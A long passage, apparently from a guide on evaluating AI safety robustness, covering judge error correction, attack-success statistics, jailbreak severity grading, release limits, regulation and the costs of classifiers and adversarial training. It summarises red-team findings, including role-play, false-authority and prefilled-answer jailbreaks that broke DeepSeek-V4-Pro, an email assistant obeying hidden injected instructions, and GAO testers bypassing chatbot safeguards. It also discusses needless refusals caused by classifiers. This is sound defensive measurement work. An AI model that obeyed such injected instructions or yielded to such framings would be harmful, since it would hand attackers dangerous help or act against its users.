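The judge's errors are large enough to affect the ordinary Resilience Gap too. Goel and colleagues measured them on 921 items with known labels, after applying the attack tactics to the items. The judge missed 17.1% of violating answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of non-violating ones.

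This reading assumes that the false non-violating rate is a share of the truly violating answers and the false violating rate is a share of the truly non-violating ones. The paper doesn't say this, but the results for the rejected judges support it. One had a false non-violating rate of 84.8%, and another had a false violating rate of 75.9%. If these were shares of all answers, at least 84.8% of the test set would be violating and at least 75.9% non-violating, which is impossible because they add up to more than 100%.

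Let $v$ be the true share of violating answers, $q$ the share the judge flags, $m$ its miss rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The judge flags most of the violating answers and some of the safe ones:

$$q=(1-m)\,v+f\,(1-v).$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$v=\frac{q-f}{1-m-f}.$$

If $m$ and $f$ are the same in both runs, the false-alarm term in the numerator cancels when one run is subtracted from the other, and

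$$\text{true gap}=\frac{\text{measured gap}}{1-m-f}=\frac{19.81}{1-0.171-0.297}=\frac{19.81}{0.532}\approx 37\text{ points}.$$

The judge would then be hiding almost half of the real gap. (It was still the best of the five by this measure. The denominator for the other four would have been between 0.127 and 0.485.)

It would be tempting to report 37 points, but the same formula gives an absurd result for the ordinary run. The judge flagged 20.11% of those answers, so

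$$v_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{0.2011-0.297}{0.532}\approx -18\%.$$

A model can't give violating answers minus 18% of the time, so the judge must have wrongly flagged about 20% or less of the safe answers in the ordinary run, rather than 29.7%. At 29.7%, it would have flagged about that share of all answers even if all of them had been safe. A lower rate is plausible because Goel and colleagues measured the judge's error rates only on attacked prompts.

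Each run therefore needs its own error rates. For the attacked run, the published rates give a true violation rate of 19.2%. For the ordinary run nobody has published any, but it is possible to try several false-alarm rates while keeping the miss rate at 17.1%:

| False-alarm rate, ordinary run | True violation rate, ordinary run | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20.1% | 0% | 19 points |
| 15% | 7.5% | 12 points |
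| 10% | 13.9% | 5 points |
| 5% | 19.4% | About zero |

In the last row, the attacks have no overall effect, and the whole measured gap comes from extra false alarms under attack. That would be surprising, given how well jailbreaks work in other tests, but it is consistent with the published figures. The true gap could also be larger than any in the table. If the false-alarm rate under attack were 20% rather than 29.7%, the true violation rate under attack would be 32%.

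The image version of the benchmark has the opposite problem, since it lacks the judge's error rates for the attacked run. Goel and colleagues tested five models on combinations of text and pictures, and the average safe rate fell from 83.25% on unmodified prompts to 57.98% under attack. They compared the judge with human labels only on the unmodified prompts, where it missed 5.5% of violating answers and wrongly flagged 9.0% of safe ones.

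A developer can avoid the problem by having people label a random sample of answers from each run, including some that the judge flagged and some that it passed. If people confirm a share $a$ of the flagged answers and find violations in a share $b$ of the passed ones, then

$$v=q\,a+(1-q)\,b.$$

Suppose the judge flags 40% of the answers under attack, and people agree with half of those flags and find violations in 5% of the answers the judge passed. The true rate is then about $0.40\times 0.50+0.60\times 0.05$, or 23%. This method can't produce a negative rate, and it doesn't assume that error rates from some other test set still apply. With 400 labels in each group, the uncertainty from labelling would be about 2.3 points either way. Goel and colleagues also mention a procedure that stops collecting labels once the estimate reaches a chosen accuracy, often after about an eighth as many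 labels.

Comparing tactics requires checking the judge separately on each family of attacks. A judge that scores plain prose accurately may misjudge an answer written as code or a film script, so the family that seems strongest may only be the one the judge scores least accurately. Without such checks, Maple and colleagues decline to make strong claims about how robust any system is. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) also lists biases towards particular models and attacks among the common faults of automatic judges, along with a lack of manual checking.

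More detailed instructions can make judges more consistent. *GuidedBench* gives them separate guidelines for each harmful question, which reduced the variance between judges by at least 76%. Human labels are still necessary because judges that agree can all be wrong in the same way, and a model trained against a judge may learn to exploit its mistakes.

Goel and colleagues argue that their judge is stable enough for grading because grades compare each model with a reference system, which compensates for noise. This is reasonable for ranking models if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on all of them. But even a constant false-alarm rate makes models look more alike than they are. Suppose 5% of the reference system's answers are violations, compared with 15% of another model's. That model has three times the violation rate and should be graded Poor. With a false-alarm rate of 15% and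 a miss rate of 17.1%, the judge would flag 18.4% of the reference system's answers and 25.2% of the other model's. The model's flagged rate is only 1.4 times the reference system's, so it would be graded Good. MLCommons describes the judge's error rates as not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

### Comparing the runs prompt by prompt

Even a perfect judge would leave some uncertainty, because the 1,200 prompts are a sample of everything people might ask. For a safe rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, the standard error is

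$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With a safe rate of 80% and 1,200 prompts, the standard error is 1.15 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 2.3 points either way. If the prompts are spread evenly across hazard categories, each category has about 100, and its margin is about 8 points. If a model does 5 points worse on privacy than on hate, the difference may be due to chance.

The attacked run has far more prompts, but they are all rewrites of the same 1,200 requests. A model that refuses a request under one tactic is more likely to refuse it under another, so treating 22,800 answers as independent would make the result look much more precise than it is.

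The shared prompts are an advantage when measuring the gap, however, because the developer can compare the two answers to each request. Take a single tactic. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that go from safe to violating under attack, and $c$ the number that go the other way. The gap is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the safe rate on 1,200 seed prompts falls from 80% to 60% under attack, because 264 results change from safe to violating and 24 change from violating to safe. The gap is 20 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. Someone who treated the two runs as unrelated samples would calculate a margin of 3.6 points and would need about twice as many prompts to reduce it to 2.5. To measure the gap across several tactics, the developer can take each seed prompt's ordinary result (1 for safe, 0 for violating), subtract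 the average of its results under attack, and calculate the mean and standard error of the 1,200 differences. Goel and colleagues' benchmark stores its verdicts by seed prompt, which makes this calculation possible, but they report only the overall averages.

Comparing results prompt by prompt also shows changes that cancel out in the total. The same 20-point gap could come from 384 prompts getting worse and 144 getting better. Goel and colleagues suggest that many changes in both directions are a sign that a model's ordinary safety and its resistance to attack are largely independent. They may also be a sign of a bad judge. If the judge's false-alarm rate were 15% in the ordinary run and 29.7% under attack, a model that never gave a violating answer would still appear to change on about 36% of prompts, assuming independent mistakes, and to have a Resilience Gap of almost 15 points. Reading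 a few dozen of the pairs that changed is a quick way to check whether the answers really differ.

### When a small gap is bad news

A model can have a small Resilience Gap because it was unsafe to begin with. A model whose safe rate falls from 55% to 50% under attack has a gap of 5 points. Another that falls from 95% to 75% has a gap of 20 points, but it is much safer both with and without the attacks. In the MLCommons results, ranking hazards by gap would make sexual content look the most resilient because it had by far the smallest loss, yet it had the lowest safe rate of any category both before and after the attacks.

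The low baseline doesn't fully explain that result. Models lost 11% of their safe answers on sexual content (6.41 out of 59.28), compared with 25% across all hazards. Perhaps attackers gain little from disguising requests that many models will answer anyway. A judge that is too strict about sexual content would also produce this pattern, because its false alarms would lower both the ordinary and attacked safe rates and shrink the difference between them. Human labels for that category would help distinguish the two explanations.

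The attack text can also confuse a model into giving a safe answer. Goel and colleagues raise this possibility for systems that do better under attack than in ordinary testing, as one of the five image models did. If a model can't decode a scrambled request for bomb-making instructions, it may reply with nonsense, which the judge will correctly mark non-violating even though the model's safeguards played no part. A more capable successor might decode the request and answer it, so the gap could grow after an upgrade even if the safeguards stayed the same.

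A developer can test for this by applying the same tactic to harmless questions. If the model answers a scrambled question about baking bread but refuses the scrambled one about bombs, its safeguards are probably working. If it can't decode either question, the tactic should count as untested for that model, and the developer should try it again on the next version.

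## Turning a score into a risk estimate and a release limit

Even a carefully measured attack success rate is only one part of a risk estimate. A developer also needs to know how many people will attack the system, how many attempts each can make, how much harm a success does and whether other safeguards will catch it. Goel and colleagues state that their grades are not intended as "an assessment of risk". They reason that an attacker needs to succeed only once, so a system that gives a few violating answers under attack could be nearly as risky as one that gives many. This argument fits weapons instructions, where one good answer may be all the attacker wants, better than it fits insults, where a thousand violating answers do far more harm than one.

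### Estimating the harm

For harms that happen often enough to count, a developer can get a rough estimate by multiplying:

$$\text{expected harm per year}=N\times S(k)\times u\times H.$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers in a year, $S(k)$ is the chance that an attacker beats the model within $k$ attempts, $u$ is the chance that the other safeguards then fail, and $H$ is the harm from one success. The attacker's budget and the cost per attempt limit $k$. An attacker with $50 can make 200 attempts at 25 cents each, or fewer if the provider suspends the account.

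The email assistant followed hidden instructions in 30% of trials. At that rate, if 200 attackers each send it one malicious email a year, it will obey about 60. If the assistant can only draft replies, and the customer catches 95% of the bad drafts, about three go out. At $200 each, the expected loss is $600 a year. If the assistant can pay invoices without asking, and the average loss per theft is $5,000, the expected loss is $300,000. Making the customer confirm payments to new recipients might stop 90% of the thefts, which would reduce the loss to $30,000. Retraining the model until its attack success rate fell to 3% would save the same amount.

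The developer has to measure $u$ on attacks that have already succeeded against the model, because the same disguise may work against both the model and the filter. If each stops 90% of attacks, 1% get past both when their failures are independent, but 10% do when the filter misses exactly the attacks that the model misses.

This calculation is of little use for rare catastrophes, because nobody knows how many people will try to make a nerve agent next year. The harm per success is also hard to measure, and most benchmarks leave it out. In GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), the testers had to use research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans they got from the four chatbots were workable. In every case, the platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing or removing information, but the testers got around them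 with common techniques. A benchmark that counted refusals would have recorded several successes for the safeguards in a conversation that ended with a feasible attack plan.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

The formula for independent attempts turns Gray Swan's one-attempt figure of 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons into a 76% chance of at least one break in 100 attempts. If a few requests always break the model and the rest never do, an attacker who keeps repeating one request still has only a 1.4% chance. Many intermediate cases are possible as well:

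| Possible source of the 1.4% | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request breaks the model 1.4% of the time | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| One request in ten breaks it 14% of the time, and the others never do | 1.4% | 7.8% | 10% |
| 1.4% of requests always break it, and the others never do | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The first row is the worst case for a given one-attempt average, provided the attacker doesn't learn between attempts. Differences between requests can only lower the later figures, because the attacker wastes attempts on requests that will never work. An attacker who does learn can succeed more often than the first row shows.

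The last row is reassuring only if the attacker needs an answer to one particular request. An attacker who would accept an answer to any of 100 different requests can try each one once. If those requests are a random sample, the chance that at least one works is again 76%.

Gray Swan's contest in November 2026 is evidence that the simple formula can fail badly. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If each message independently had the overall 2.8% chance of breaking a model, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. Only 26% of participants got one, and those who did averaged 133 breaks each. This may be partly because many participants gave up after a few messages. Skill probably mattered too, as did the choice of target, since the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest.

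A developer should therefore measure $S(k)$ directly by making many attempts at each request and reporting the share of requests broken after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. It isn't necessary to run a separate test for each number. If $c$ of $n$ independent attempts at a request succeeded, the estimated chance that $k$ attempts would include a success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which the developer then averages over all requests. For example, if 2 of 100 attempts succeeded, the chance of success within 10 attempts is about 19%. This formula doesn't work for people who adjust each attempt to the last reply, because the order of their attempts matters. For them, the developer should record how many attempts each person needed before the first success, including those who never succeeded.

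The shape of the resulting curve can help the developer choose safeguards. If it levels off after 10 attempts, suspending accounts after 20 will achieve little, and the developer should look at the requests that succeeded. If it is still rising at 100, limiting attempts could help a lot, provided attackers can't open new accounts.

### What a test with no failures can prove

Well-defended systems often pass a whole test without a single failure. This doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

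$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A system with no failures in 300 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. If attempts were independent, that rate would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

The same reasoning tells a developer how large a test to plan:

| Failures seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
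|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 475 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

These numbers are valid only if the judge catches every failure. If it misses 17.1% of them, as Goel and colleagues' judge did, the bound for 300 clean trials rises from 1% to 1.2%. A more serious problem is that the trials may not be independent, for example if many are rewrites of the same few requests. The bound also covers only attacks like the ones in the test, so it can't rule out a new technique that works every time.

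### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

A dispute in June 2026 showed how much can depend on the harm per success. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government bodies, private organisations and internal teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

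The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The safeguards had clearly failed, but it was much less clear that an attacker had gained anything. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but outsiders with access to the same models and the Amazon report could check it.

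Anthropic trained a new classifier (a small model that screens requests and answers) that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't measure the chance of stopping the next one.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for judging such cases. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that they also wanted a standard definition of a universal jailbreak. The early draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned covers only cybersecurity. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor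 scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain the technique?

If the jailbreak gives attackers no new capability, the assessment stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if no fix is likely soon or if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

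Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. This comparison is a sensible way to measure the extra harm one jailbreak does, but it includes other companies' models, so a developer's jailbreak is rated less severe whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards. If every developer reasoned this way, each could use the others' weak safeguards to excuse its own.

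A developer can fill in only part of the questionnaire from robustness benchmarks. Timm and colleagues' test of whether one technique works on most requests in a domain gives evidence of breadth, and a curve of success against attempts gives evidence of how much effort an attack takes. To find out whether the model's answers give an attacker anything new, the developer needs experts to compare them with what other tools can do.

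The Frontier Model Forum's rating scale, which Ferreira reported in November 2026, is still a proposal. It is modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, and its criteria closely match the first three of Anthropic's questions. Agreeing on a scale would not settle who applies it. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to the findings of FAR.AI, which he leads, but dispute their severity and set their own timelines for fixes. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to collect jailbreak reports centrally, assess their severity and match the response to it.

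### Setting limits before the test

A developer who chooses a limit after seeing the score will be tempted to choose one the model meets. Goel and colleagues recommend setting a maximum Resilience Gap for each hazard before release. They let the developer choose the numbers, which is reasonable because harm differs so much between hazards and products.

However, a limit on the gap alone can pass one hazard and fail another that is safer under attack. If the limit had been 20 points for the average results of Goel and colleagues' 39 text models, violent crimes would have passed with a gap of 19.33 points, even though only 55.85% of answers under attack were safe. Intellectual property would have failed with a gap of 22.26 points, even though its safe rate under attack, 65.87%, was the highest of any hazard. A minimum safe rate under attack fixes this. The gap is still worth limiting, because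 a large gap means that ordinary safety tests are a poor guide to how the system behaves under attack.

The developer also has to decide how to treat uncertainty. Suppose the maximum gap is 5 percentage points, and on 1,200 prompts 60 answers go from safe to violating under one attack tactic while 12 go the other way. The measured gap is 4 points, but the 95% range is about 2.6 to 5.4, so the true gap may exceed the limit. A cautious rule would require the whole range to be below 5. This rule also encourages larger tests, because more prompts narrow the range and make a model whose true gap is below 5 more likely to pass. If any measured gap below 5 were enough, a model whose true gap is above 5 would be more likely to pass on a small, noisy test.

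Limits for individual hazards need far more prompts than most benchmarks have. If 5 of 100 prompts get worse and 1 gets better, the gap is again 4 points, but the margin is 4.7 points either way. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 2,200 prompts for that hazard alone.

The developer should also fix the number of test runs in advance. A model whose true gap is exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of measuring below it on any one test. If the developer runs three independent tests and keeps the best result, that chance rises to about 87.5%.

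Goel and colleagues suggest setting three limits for the judge before testing: how precise the estimate of its error rate must be, how much risk of missing that precision to accept, and the error rate below which a fixed margin is enough. For example, a company might require 95% confidence that the estimate is within 10% of the true error rate. If the true rate were 17%, the estimate would have to be within 1.7 percentage points of it.

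### The ISO/IEC 42001 cycle

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. It works as a cycle in which the organisation plans, acts, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. Goel and colleagues match the steps of this cycle to their benchmark:

| Step in the standard | What the developer does with the results |
|---|---|
| Policy and objectives (clauses 5 and 6) | Set target grades and a maximum gap for each hazard |
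| Risk assessment (6.1) | Use the safe rates and gaps to identify and rank risks, including foreseeable misuse |
| Risk treatment (6.1.3) | Choose remedies, such as filters or human review, and write down why |
| Impact assessment | Document who could be harmed, and what risk remains after treatment |
| Operation (8) | Keep track of versions and test again when something important changes |
| Performance evaluation (9.1) | Watch trends and the judge's accuracy, with thresholds that trigger a reassessment or rollback |
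| Internal audit and management review (9.2 and 9.3) | Check that the results are reproducible and put them before senior managers |
| Improvement (10) | Start corrective action when a gap exceeds its limit, then retest |

Suppose a bank is preparing to release a customer-service chatbot. It has set limits of at most 5 points for the privacy gap and at least 95% for the safe rate under attack. The first test finds a privacy gap of 12 points. The bank records the failure in its risk assessment, adds a filter that stops the chatbot from revealing account details, and explains that choice in its Statement of Applicability, the document that lists an organisation's controls and the reasons for them. The chatbot meets both limits in a second test on new prompts. Managers then review the remaining risk and decide whether to release it.

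Goel and colleagues list model updates, changes in how people use the system and new classes of attack as reasons to test again. For the bank, model updates would include those made by its supplier, and the bank would be wise to test again after changing the filter or the chatbot's instructions too. Letting the chatbot transfer money would be a change in use. Even if the attack success rate stayed the same, each success would do much more harm, so the bank would need new limits. The bank should also test again if it offers the service in Spanish, because the benchmark covers only English.

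Retesting matters even when the product hasn't changed, because attackers keep finding new techniques. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST says the proof supports a security model of continuous monitoring and updating.

Goel and colleagues list seven records for auditors:

1. the exact version of the benchmark, including the judge's settings and the grade limits
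2. the hardware and software that ran the test
3. a log of prompts, answers, times, model versions and attack settings, with digital fingerprints that reveal later changes
4. the results and Resilience Gap for each hazard
5. the updated risk and impact assessments
6. the remedies chosen, with reasons
7. the minutes of the management review

Comparing releases requires the first and third records. If the gap shrinks from 12 points to 4, the developer needs to know whether the model improved or somebody changed the judge. A tester can check by running the saved answers from the old release through the new judge.

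Goel and colleagues also require a tested plan for going back to the previous version when the benchmark itself is updated. The same condition would be useful for model releases, because a threshold that triggers a rollback doesn't help if the company has already shut down the old version or never checked that it could restore it.

### What company frameworks and the law require

The largest developers usually assess what a model can do before they consider its robustness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the common pattern, in which a company identifies severe risks, sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. A high attack success rate therefore matters much more for a model that could help an expert break into a power grid than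 for one that couldn't.

Anthropic's June launch shows how this can affect a release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic based access on the strength of the safeguards, releasing Fable 5 to the public with strong ones and giving Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It has since promised that when a new model substantially advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners early access to both the model and its safeguards for testing before a broad release.

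Company frameworks are often vague about what result would stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. A company's statement that testers found no universal jailbreak is more convincing if the company said beforehand how much testing it would require and what it would do if they found one.

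The EU's AI Act legally requires some robustness work, starting on different dates for different systems. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to do and document adversarial testing. The requirement has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a sample safety framework based mainly on the EU's code of practice for such models. It is a useful starting point for companies that have to write their own.

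Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. This includes measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data where appropriate. These duties were postponed in 2026 and will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act sets no minimum score for an "appropriate" level, so developers will have to justify their own limits.

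## Choosing between retraining, adversarial training and outside safeguards

When a system fails more often than its limit allows, the overall score is little help in deciding what to fix. Suppose three chatbots each fail 30% of attacks in a test that spreads its prompts evenly over four hazards and four attack tactics. The first fails 75% of the attacks aimed at private data and 15% of the attacks for each of the other three hazards. The second fails 90% of the role-play attacks and 10% of the attacks using each of the other three tactics. The third fails about 30% of attacks whatever the hazard or tactic.

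The first chatbot's training data probably contained too few examples about private data. The second chatbot might benefit from adversarial training on role-play. The third probably has a weak base model or weak safeguards around it. All three diagnoses are guesses, but each takes fairly little work to check.

### Checking the diagnosis

To check for missing training data, the developer can send plain requests for private data, with no attack. If the chatbot answers them, it hasn't learned to refuse that kind of request. The developer can then train a copy of the model on a few hundred new examples and test it on other requests of the same kind. A clear improvement confirms that training data was missing. If the chatbot already refuses the plain requests, more data of that kind probably won't help much.

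Running the same tactics on every hazard shows whether a model's failures come from the hazard or the tactic. Otherwise, a model can look weak on a hazard only because that hazard's prompts use the strongest tactics. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which introduces a Chinese safety benchmark, found that models ranked differently from one hazard to the next, so a single overall rate would have hidden where each one failed. But its rate for each hazard mixes several attack methods, so the rates don't show why the models failed.

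It also helps to compare results across models, because a pattern they all share may come from the test's requests rather than a gap in one developer's data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, broke down attacks on seven models by HarmBench category. Misinformation and cybercrime had the highest average success rates, and harassment had the lowest rate for every model. Many of the study's finer categories held only one to five requests, too few for a reliable rate.

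When a model is weak to one tactic, the developer should test that tactic on every hazard and in several new wordings. A filter may be enough if only the original wording works, but adversarial training on many variants is more likely to help if the new wordings work too. The developer should also test ordinary requests as a baseline, because some famous tactics have very little effect. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), standard jailbreak templates barely raised the share of unsafe answers from two Qwen models, and MiniMax-M3 gave fewer unsafe answers with the templates than without them. Unsafe answers became steadily more common as conversations went on, so long conversations would make better training examples for these models. Training them on one-message templates would be mostly wasted effort.

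When failures are everywhere, the developer should test the model with its outside safeguards switched off and then add them one at a time. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this with a sample of prompts that people had written while trying to jailbreak a Claude model:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Safety-trained model | About 14% |
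| Safety-trained model with an input classifier | 2% |
| Safety-trained model with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is surprisingly low, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. Safety training made little difference on these prompts, and the classifiers stopped most of what remained. If the rate had stayed near 14% with the classifiers in place, the developer would know to fix the classifiers first.

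### An old jailbreak that still worked

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, through its maker's own service. The model blocked every plain harmful request, in areas from chemical weapons to cyberattacks. Three simple attacks then got past it almost every time:

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
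|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | 100% | About 15 minutes | The user's message |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | Also the developer's instructions |
| Prewritten start to the answer | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | Also the opening of the model's answer |

The model refused every plain request, so its failures are unlikely to come from missing data about particular hazards. It could recognise the requests, but its refusals failed when the framing changed, so training on more examples of plain refusals would probably achieve little. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so it wasn't too confused to give harmful help.

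The public jailbreak had circulated on social media as an attack on the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. DeepSeek could have found this out by running the prompt before release.

Software engineers keep a *regression suite*, a collection of tests for old faults that they rerun on every new version. An AI developer can do the same with every attack that has worked on its models. For each attack, it should store the exact text, the model version it worked on and a few rewordings, to catch a fix that only blocks the original wording. It should also store harmless requests in the same format, to catch a fix that blocks the format itself. Passing a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of robustness, but a developer has no excuse for releasing a model that fails on attacks it already knew about, especially an open-weight model, because it can't patch copies that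 people have already downloaded.

Academic attacks are a poor substitute for a developer's own list of attacks. Ubicloud, a cloud provider, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 93.5 out of 100 for resisting two well-known automated jailbreak methods but 59 for resisting prompt injection. Ubicloud used small subsets of the benchmarks, so the exact scores are unreliable. Even so, a model can resist those two methods and still be jailbroken by a paragraph copied from social media.

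### What adversarial training costs image classifiers

If the diagnosis points to adversarial training, the developer needs to know how it will affect ordinary performance. The best figures are for image classifiers. For each of the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, Bunzel subtracted the clean accuracy of comparable standard models from the model's own.

The result depends heavily on what counts as comparable. One of Bunzel's comparisons uses the best standard model on a public leaderboard, which may have a much better design or far more training data. Another uses a standard model with the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers), which comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. Bunzel found an exact match for 90 models and used a related architecture for another 94. These are the average losses in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

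| Images and budget | Average robust accuracy | Loss against matched models | Loss against exact matches only | Loss against the best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance of 0.5 | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The loss is much larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten. But only ten of the CIFAR-100 models had exact matches. The standard accuracies also come from published papers and model collections whose training methods differ, so the comparison can be inaccurate even when the match is exact.

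Average clean accuracy makes adversarial training look worse than it is for someone choosing a model today, because the averages include weak early models. Under the 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10, the average is 87.5% for all 98 models but 93.7% for the ten most robust. A developer should use the loss in clean accuracy for the model being considered, measured against a version trained without adversarial training, and train that version if nobody has published one.

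### When the robust model is worth it

Whether losing a few points of clean accuracy is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes a CIFAR-10 model with 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy. By comparison, a hypothetical standard model might get 97% of ordinary pictures right and every attacked picture wrong.

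Let $q$ be the share of pictures that an attacker has altered, and let a mistake on an altered picture cost $c$ times as much as a mistake on an ordinary one. The expected costs per picture are

$$\text{standard}=0.03\,(1-q)+c\,q,\qquad \text{robust}=0.0675\,(1-q)+0.2931\,c\,q.$$

The robust model loses 3.75 points on ordinary pictures and gains 70.69 points on attacked ones. The two costs are equal when

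$$q=\frac{0.0375}{0.0375+0.7069\,c}.$$

If all mistakes cost the same, the robust model is better once about 5% of pictures are attacked. If an attacked mistake costs 20 times as much, the threshold falls to about 0.3%. The same calculation with the average CIFAR-10 model from Bunzel's comparison gives much higher thresholds:

| Robust model | Break-even with equal costs | Break-even if attacked mistakes cost 20 times as much |
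|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' model | 5.0% | 0.26% |
| Average model under the 8/255 budget (87.49% clean, 53.44% robust) | 15% | 0.9% |

The standard model is clearly the better choice for a photo-sorting app that nobody has reason to attack. For a system that checks identity documents, the robust model could be better even if attacks are rare, because a fraud might cost far more than 20 times as much as asking an honest customer for another photograph.

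The calculation treats $q$ as fixed, but attackers choose targets where attacks work, and a company that sees few attacks today may see many more once somebody publishes a method. The robust model's advantage also shrinks if an attacker can try several pictures. An attacker who can submit five different pictures and needs only one mistake would beat the robust model about 82% of the time if the failures are independent.

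Training such a model also takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues used 50 million computer-generated images and 2,000 passes of training for this result, and they didn't have the computing power to repeat every experiment to measure random variation. A company that needs a robust classifier for its own kind of picture can't simply download one trained on CIFAR-10.

### How well classifiers protect language models

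A classifier placed around a language model involves the same trade-off, but with needless refusals instead of lost accuracy. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of rules describing permitted and forbidden content. Language models write example requests and answers for each rule. The developer then translates, rewords and disguises these examples and trains the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's message, and the other rescores the answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

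Sharma and colleagues first tested a strict prototype. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attacks, no outside tester got adequately detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes it useless as a product. A later version, which covered chemical weapons, cut the success rate of attacks that differed from those in its training data from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, with a more noticeable rise on chemistry questions, and running costs rose by 23.7%.

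If a needless refusal and a successful attack do equal harm, those figures imply that the classifiers break even when attacks make up about 0.46% of conversations. Real chemical-weapons attackers are surely much rarer than that. If they account for one conversation in a million, the classifiers are worth using as long as a successful attack does at least 4,700 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That is easily true of help with chemical weapons, but clearly not of mild insults.

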